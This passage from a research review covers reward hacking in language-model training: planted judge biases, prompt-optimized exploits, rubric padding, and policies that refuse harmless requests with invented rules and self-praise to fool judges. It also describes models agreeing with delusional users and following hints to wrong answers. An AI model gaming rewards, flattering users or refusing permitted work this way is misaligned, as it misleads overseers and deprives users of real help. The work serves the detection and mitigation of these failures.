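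The two conditions overlap more than they seem to. An answer without the feature needs 0.99 from the clean judge to count as high-scoring, but an answer with it needs only 0.49, so the bonus itself raises the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature. M(t) is still useful for checking that the bonus judge detects the intended pattern.

| Tasks | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
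|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Four of the ranges span fewer than 15 steps, so the choice of thresholds hardly matters in those runs. In the format run, the range covers 142 steps because the policy adopted the structure gradually, so a single onset step is not very informative.

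People can see the features too. Five of the researchers labelled the feature as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 answers from four of the runs, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

### Why some flaws take longer to find

The odds ratios in the last column are Wang and colleagues' explanation for the spread in onsets. They come from the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run. Call an answer successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If the feature appears in a share $p_s$ of successful answers and a share $p_u$ of unsuccessful ones, then

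$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_s} \div \frac{p_u}{1 - p_u}$$

If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.111 and 0.205, and the odds ratio is 0.54. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers.

Within each set of tasks, the onset is always later when the ratio is lower. This may be because training makes good answers more likely from the start, which also spreads the features that often appear in them. A feature that appears mostly in poor answers gets a bonus, but the low clean score cancels much of it.

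The evidence comes from only six runs, and Wang and colleagues' own follow-up weakens it. They repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and at 1.0. In their figures the relation fails at both values, although they report that it held throughout. At 0.3, the lexical feature on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format feature on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but an earlier onset (step 133 against 316). At 1.0, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.95, and the lexical feature again came first, at step 70 against 262. Even at 0.5, the expected order disappears if the ratios are calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60. The odds ratio alone therefore can't predict which flaw a policy will find first. The explanation could still be right, because these comparisons mix two sets of tasks and the format feature may have been late for another reason.

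The other reason could be that the format is hard to write. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times, it produced the lexical feature every time, tone in 99% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. The format also spread slowly after the policy had found the flaw. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, whatever the value of α, while the lexical feature on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps. Only one hacked run had a feature this difficult, though, so the explanation rests on a single case.

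A larger bonus also made the onset earlier, but part of that effect comes from how onset is defined. The gap thresholds stayed the same, so the lowest one required 27% of answers to earn the bonus when α was 0.3 and only 8% when α was 1.0. Prevalence doesn't depend on α in this way. For the lexical feature, it reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80 as α rose, so the policy did learn it faster. For the format, it reached 20% at about step 170 for every value of α.

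### A gap can grow while answers improve

In CHERRL, the clean score cancels out of the proxy gap, so the gap measures how widely the policy exploits the planted flaw, not whether its answers have got worse.

The onset has the same limitation, since Wang and colleagues' test for it uses only the gap and prevalence. Reward hacking also requires that quality stays level or falls, which the test does not check. A policy that learned to say "feel free to ask" while steadily improving its medical advice would still get an onset date.

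The gap limits how large the harm can be. The change in the clean score equals the change in the proxy minus the change in the gap, so if the gap has grown by 0.30 and the proxy has not fallen, the clean score has fallen by at most 0.30.

To find out whether harm occurred, a researcher has to look at the clean curve or test the trained models separately. Wang and colleagues did both. The separate tests were IFBench, which measures instruction following, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and the HealthBench benchmark for the others:

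| Training reward | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Clean judge + lexical bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Clean judge + self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Clean judge + format bonus | 27.3 | not hacked |
| Clean judge + tone bonus | not hacked | 43.2 |

All six hacked models did worse than the model trained on the clean judge alone. The two HealthBench models trained with the lexical and tone bonuses still finished above the starting model, but the other four finished below it. The onset measure does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

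A different judge could have missed some of this damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers to general requests, the model trained on VerInstruct with a self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favours some of the habits that the bonus encouraged.

The clean curve depends on the accuracy of the clean judge, which Wang and colleagues checked by hand. They sampled 24 evaluation steps from different runs, and two of the researchers divided the answers between them and graded them with the judge's own rubrics and guidelines. The human and automatic scores differed by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is decent evidence that the judge applies a rubric much as a careful person would. But the graders were checking their own paper's judge, they report no answers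 that both of them graded, and because they used the judge's rubrics, the check could not reveal anything those rubrics leave out.

They also give one average for all answers, although the comparison that matters most is between answers from before and after the onset. If the judge scored ordinary answers accurately and overrated self-praising ones by 0.2, the average error could be about 0.1, and much of the harm would not show in the clean curve. The proxy gap would be unaffected, because any error in the clean score cancels out of it.

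### Finding the onset from logs alone

Outside such an experiment, developers have the policy's answers and their proxy scores but no record of the bias. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether an LLM agent could use training logs to find when the policy began exploiting the bias. The agent gets the step number, prompt, answer, proxy score and rubric. It samples answers from early, middle and late in training, guesses what has changed, and writes code to count the suspected feature at different steps. Then it narrows the search to the steps where the count rises.

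Using the model Qwen3.5-plus, the agent missed the six reference onsets by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimate for that run still fell within the range. Each run cost about five cents in model fees. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, missed the onsets by a total of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used.

Two simpler monitors read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step on its own. Both missed all three HealthBench runs, and giving one of them the proxy scores did not help. A single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is not suspicious. The evidence is the increase in such endings, from hardly any at step 50 to a great many later.

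All six runs in this test had been hacked, so the agent's false-alarm rate on healthy runs is unknown. The agent was better at identifying when a change began than what the change was. It called the lexical feature on HealthBench "length inflation" and described the tone feature as padding with commentary. These may have been loose labels for extra closing phrases. The answers may also have grown longer for a reason other than the planted flaw, in which case the agent dated the planted change partly from that growth in length.

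### Exploits written into a prompt

In CHERRL, the policy's strategy is hidden in its weights, and researchers have to infer it from the answers. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead optimized the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request, and left the weights unchanged. In their optimizer, GEPA, one language model answers a batch of tasks, and another reads the answers and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to increase the reward. GEPA keeps a revision if it raises the average reward on that batch, and repeats the process.

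The resulting prompts state the exploit openly more often than models trained by reinforcement learning do in their reasoning. One includes an instruction never to "express doubt about your own answer". In many runs, the optimizer was explicitly asked to look for reward hacks, so the hacking rates from those runs show what a reward makes possible, not how often a model would hack without encouragement.

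Biddulph and Carroll planted flaws in three settings. In the first, models answered multiple-choice questions, and half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy rewarded the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward, their name for the clean measure, always rewarded the correct answer. One type of hint was a black square beside a wrong option. With the best prompt for that hint, the model chose the marked option every time and got a proxy reward of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.39.

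These numbers imply that it answered 78% of the unmarked questions correctly. A model that ignored the squares and answered 78% of all questions correctly would have had a true reward of 0.78 and a proxy reward of about 0.4. Its proxy gap would have been roughly −0.4, compared with +0.5 for the hacking model. A gap of zero in this setting would therefore have meant that the model was already following many of the hints, not that it was behaving honestly.

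The second setting simulates users who ask about a delusional idea, such as a parked car that follows them everywhere. A summary of past conversations shows whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The true reward averages five ratings: whether the answer offers a realistic explanation, suggests talking to a person, says that there is no evidence, shows empathy and teaches relevant facts. This score is reduced if the answer agrees too much with the user. The proxy is the same as the true reward for sceptical users, but rewards agreement for trusting users. The best prompt reached a proxy reward of 0.83 and a true reward of 0.46, and the model agreed with 92% of trusting users.

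Biddulph and Carroll say that this true reward is a stand-in and that maximizing it would be undesirable, because not every worried question calls for a referral and maximum empathy. Their optimizer still pushed in that direction, often producing prompts that tell the model to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, which is one of the five criteria. For these users, who make up half of the total, the proxy and the true reward are identical, so the supposedly clean measure was itself the training target and this behaviour adds nothing to the gap.

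### Taking apart a two-part measure

The third setting is a word game. The model has to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair occurs in the same set phrase, and then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole response. If it rejects any link, the score is 0. Otherwise, a chain of two words scores 1.0, and each further word lowers the score by 0.1. This proxy discourages the self-criticism the user asked for, because a model that admits a weak link helps the judge reject it.

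The true reward has two equally weighted parts:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{q + c}{2}$$

Here q is the score the same judge gives the chain with all commentary removed, and c is 1 if the response contains a genuine criticism of its own chain and 0 otherwise. A criticism that the model immediately takes back, as in "this may be weak, but it is a common phrase", does not count.

Because the weights are equal, an invalid chain with an honest criticism gets a true reward of 0.50, while a valid three-word chain without self-criticism gets only 0.45. A user who mainly wants a working chain would rank the valid one higher.

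Still, the two parts show where a change comes from. In this setting a response counts as hacked exactly when c is 0, so the average of c is 1 minus the hacking rate, and q follows from the true reward. The best prompt had a proxy reward of 0.63, a true reward of 0.24 and a hacking rate of 92%, so c was 0.08 and q was 0.40. The judge therefore gave the same chains 0.63 with their confident commentary and 0.40 without it. The 0.23 difference is a fair estimate of how much the commentary misled the judge. The full proxy gap of 0.39 is larger because it also counts the missing self-criticism.

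Biddulph and Carroll then had another LLM edit the optimized prompts to remove the exploit. In one prompt from the multiple-choice setting, the editor deleted an instruction to follow the hint regardless of "factual accuracy" and kept only the rule about how to format the answer. Optimization had generally raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. Editing lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. For the word game, they report averages for two versions of the editor:

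| System prompt | Hacking rate | True reward | Self-criticism (c) | Chain quality (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Edited to remove a named exploit | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Edited with a general definition of hacking | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The last two columns follow from the first two by arithmetic. They show that the whole gain in true reward came from more self-criticism. The chains were no better after editing, and the small changes in q are well within the statistical error. Someone who saw only the rise from 0.39 to 0.49 could easily have concluded that the model had become better at the game.

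The table also shows that knowing the specific flaw mattered mainly in one of the three settings. There, an editor given only a general definition of reward hacking left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", because it had not seen that users were asking for a critique. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Biddulph and Carroll checked their LLM judges against two people, who each labelled 120 items. The judges matched the human labels 88% of the time, and the two people matched each other 93% of the time. But 90 of the 120 items concerned whether a prompt or a chain of reasoning states the exploit. Only 30 concerned whether a response was hacked, and on those the judges matched the human labels in 48 of 60 comparisons, or 80%. In two responses to the word game, the judge gave credit for self-criticism that the model had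 taken back, which lowers the measured hacking rate and raises the true reward. The check did not cover the five-part sycophancy score or the judge of chain quality, so the true rewards are less well supported than the 88% figure suggests.

### Separate grades for hacking and quality

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two parts separate instead of averaging them. It uses School of Reward Hacks, an existing set of tasks whose prompts include an exploitable method for grading the answer. For example, a model might be asked for a summary and told that the score depends on how many keywords it contains.

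Their LLM judge checks whether each response is a hack, meaning that it exploits the announced metric in a way the person would clearly not want. It also rates from 1 to 5 how well the response serves the request, ignoring the metric, and checks whether the response is degenerate (empty, cut off or stuck in a loop). Under the judge's instructions, a mediocre answer is not a hack if it really attempts the task. Keyword stuffing and word-for-word repetition count as hacks, so the hack check also catches some filler.

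Meek and colleagues were testing a way to suppress hacking by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. A stronger push means less hacking but more risk of breaking the model:

| Intervention | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Optimized vector, strength 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Optimized vector, strength 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

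The hacking rate alone overstates the benefit of the stronger setting. It halved that rate compared with the weaker setting, but the share of honest and complete answers rose by only one percentage point, so it mostly replaced hacked answers with broken ones.

An answer counts as "honest and complete" if it is neither hacked nor degenerate, so a dull or unhelpful answer qualifies. The quality grade from 1 to 5 would show whether the qualifying answers were any good, but the results table does not include it. The judgments are also not fully independent, because the same judge makes them all in one reply after reading an example of the hack. Having just called an answer a hack, the judge may grade its quality more harshly. Asking for the quality grade in a separate request, without the example, would reduce that risk.

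### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws are limited to those that somebody thought of. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research, the researchers wanted a collection of transcripts in which agents cheat. But agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and the cases that occurred were of only a few types, such as invented results. The researchers therefore listed possible hacks and inserted them into transcripts. The finished benchmark has 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones, so a detector's score mostly reflects how well it detects the kinds of cheating on that list.

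Planted flaws may also be too easy to exhaust. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports experiments in which models searched for loopholes in regulations. Progress levelled off early on invented regulations with planted loopholes, once the models had found those loopholes. Training on historical regulations kept turning up new exploits as the researchers closed old ones. The best model trained only on historical regulations beat models trained directly on the invented ones at finding the planted loopholes, by more than 15 percentage points.

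CHERRL's flaws are also simpler than a real judge's biases. Each run has only one flaw, which a yes-or-no check can detect, and it adds the same bonus to good and bad answers. A real judge's preference for thorough-looking answers varies in degree and overlaps with its preference for good ones. CHERRL's bonus is also large. Wang and colleagues tested none below 0.3, so their onsets are weak evidence of how quickly a policy would find a bias worth 0.02.

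The more serious limitation is that the clean score is part of the reward, so the policy can exploit the clean judge's biases without widening the gap. This may have happened in the runs without a bonus. The model trained on VerInstruct with the clean judge alone improved at following instructions, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 10.3 to 8.5. The corresponding HealthBench model improved on medical questions, but its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The models may have learned to exploit the clean judge, or narrow training may simply have made them worse at other things. The proxy gap cannot distinguish between these explanations, because without a bonus the proxy and the clean measure are the same score and the gap is always zero. Telling them apart would require grading the same answers with a judge that was not used in training.

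## Training runs graded again by stronger judges

Researchers can also grade a training run a second time, with a judge that isn't used to compute the reward. This can expose flaws that nobody planted or knew about, although the second judge can also be wrong.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking quality through a whole training run takes far more human comparisons than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three researchers at OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted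 each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The proxy score kept rising as optimization went on. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the best choice is to pick from about 12 answers, which improves the gold score by 0.625 standard deviations. Picking the proxy's favourite from about 1,400 answers is then no better than taking one at random. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data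 up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping the run early.

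Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly select answers whose noise happened to be positive. The gold score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score. The researchers attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving answers.

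The gold model produced the labels, so the experiment does not measure how that model differs from people. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxies on the same data and set the reward to either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. Both rules kept the gold score from falling in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning they did so only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a plain average, the gold score still fell in best-of-n selection when the labels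 were noisy. The two rules help when the proxies make different mistakes, but if all five overrate the same kind of answer, the lowest score will also be too high.

The 2022 experiments had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, three researchers at MIT supply one. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the average gain in gold reward is at most

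$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more KL divergence than log M can support brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only about 0.7.

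The researchers then varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score in best-of-n selection. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so gains clearly slow down as M grows, but it is less clear which formula they follow. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by 40%. The researchers only selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not train a policy or use human preferences.

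### A panel of three judges

In all of these experiments, the gold model had also supplied the proxy's training labels. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a second set of judges that had no part in the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's came from the judges.

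On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were wrong acceptances. In science, it wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%.

To follow what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. For criterion k of prompt i at checkpoint t, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge gives credit now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. With $w_{ik}$ as the weight of the criterion,

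$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects six of them, the rate is 60%. The measure is cautious in one respect, because it counts a criterion as rejected only if all three panel members reject it.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It rose in the same way in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

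The starting values mostly reflect the weak judge's ordinary mistakes, so the rise is better evidence of exploitation. Part of the rise may happen without exploitation, though, because a policy probably satisfies the easy criteria first, and a larger share of the new credits after that will be mistakes. A criterion also counts as newly credited if it loses credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next.

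In the medical run with the weak judge, the policy kept most of its gains even as the exploitation rate rose. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen only to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

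Mahmoud and colleagues used an LLM to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, for example by naming a medicine but not its main risk. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

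The panel's authority rests on a comparison with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. The score for this comparison, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the two verdicts:

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
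| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

These results support treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so there is little reason to assume the panel is right when it rejects a fifth of the new credits GPT-OSS-120B gave. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to score well with either training judge.

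### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three expensive models is out of reach for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each prompt. Then they calculated how probable those answers are for the same policy with the rubric in view and without it:

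$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right]$$

where o is a sampled answer and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. They call Δ the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write without the rubric much as it would write with it.

In the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so under the weak judge it could not be used to decide when to stop. Stopping at the peak of Δ had only a small practical benefit, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward.

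The method works because the policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice what any policy trained with the weak judge scored without seeing it. But Δ compares the policy's answers only with those the same policy writes when it can see the rubric. If the rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad will also bring Δ closer to zero.

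### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the rubrics themselves were at fault, using the final model from the medical run with the strong judge. The panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

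The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this with prompts from HealthBench:

| Quality | Change, RubricHub prompts | Change, HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

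On the RubricHub prompts, conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, on a scale where 4 means some unnecessary content and 1 means extreme padding. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Each of the three judges gave higher scores for completeness and lower scores for accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

The rubric-free judges still had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This probably helped the untrained model's shorter answers, so the 78.4% figure depends partly on the prompt's balance between accuracy and completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues report no human comparison of the same answers.

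The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner. A likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on things to avoid, but that cannot explain the rubric-free judges' milder ratings, because neither they nor the policy in training saw those rubrics.

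Quality fell less after training with a stronger judge. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss comes from an imbalance in RubricHub, where criteria that reward the presence of something carry 90.2% of the weight. Over the run, the share of these criteria that were satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimer criteria, which a stock sentence about seeing a doctor can often satisfy.

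Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not related to meeting these criteria, so the longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims. Meeting the criteria about errors and unwanted content was not related to length. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, or with a precision term, to see whether the losses would disappear.

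### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a remedy that leaves the rubrics unchanged. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gold judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded these answers.

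In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the proxy and gold scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, a loss of only about three points. The proxy score climbed to 72%, and this rise accounted for most of the widening gap. In the science run, the gold score fell by about 22 points, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600, which a fixed bias in the gold judge could not have caused. By then every answer reached the length limit, and late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

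Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If tidy bullet points satisfy the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt, training rewards them at every step. Rubric Dropout therefore removes a random share f of the criteria from the reward at each step:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it drops out, $w_k$ is its weight, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it. All answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Evaluation uses the whole rubric.

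Dropping criteria adds more noise to some answers' scores than to others'. For example, two answers might each lead their group by 10 points under the full rubric, one because of a single criterion worth 10 points and the other because of ten criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the first is always either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, while the second's is about 1.6. The update is therefore less reliable for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

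| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Gold score, steps 400–600 | Proxy gap, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medical | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropout hardly changed the peak score but slowed the decline that followed. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. A developer who watched the gold score and stopped training near step 200 would have kept a score of about 67% without any dropout, well above the 57% that training with dropout averaged later.

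The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues twice trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout. The evidence for science is stronger because both dropout rates improved the late gold score at all three model sizes.

One weakness of random dropping is that when several criteria reward the same thing, at least one of them usually remains. For example, one rubric for a question about rolling a die has separate criteria for the probability formula, a correct calculation and the final answer of 1/2. If three overlapping criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit.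 They report late gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent dropping. The largest gain is again for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but it comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, grouped dropping scored 1.1 points lower.

### Policies that fool the gold judge too

In all these studies, the stronger judges detected damage that the training reward missed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, compares the results of Mahmoud and colleagues with an experiment in which the stronger judge was also fooled.

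That experiment comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their strong training judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Each small judge then provided the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

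With judges that scored directly, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then sharply.

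Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, although its results would look like success on a chart. The policy made up a rule that forbade the request and added text praising the refusal. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one such policy and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it kept working.

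The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. One of these policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies built on two other models did not do as well on the benchmark. A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers learned a related trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

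Accuracy on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted which training judges led to this. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct scoring | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct scoring with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
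| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | stayed well below the training score |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

The policies fooled the gold judge only when the small training judge had copied its way of reasoning. The training judge probably copied the gold judge's weaknesses too, so the policies could find them without being trained against the gold judge. Less accurate copies had other weaknesses, which the policies exploited first.

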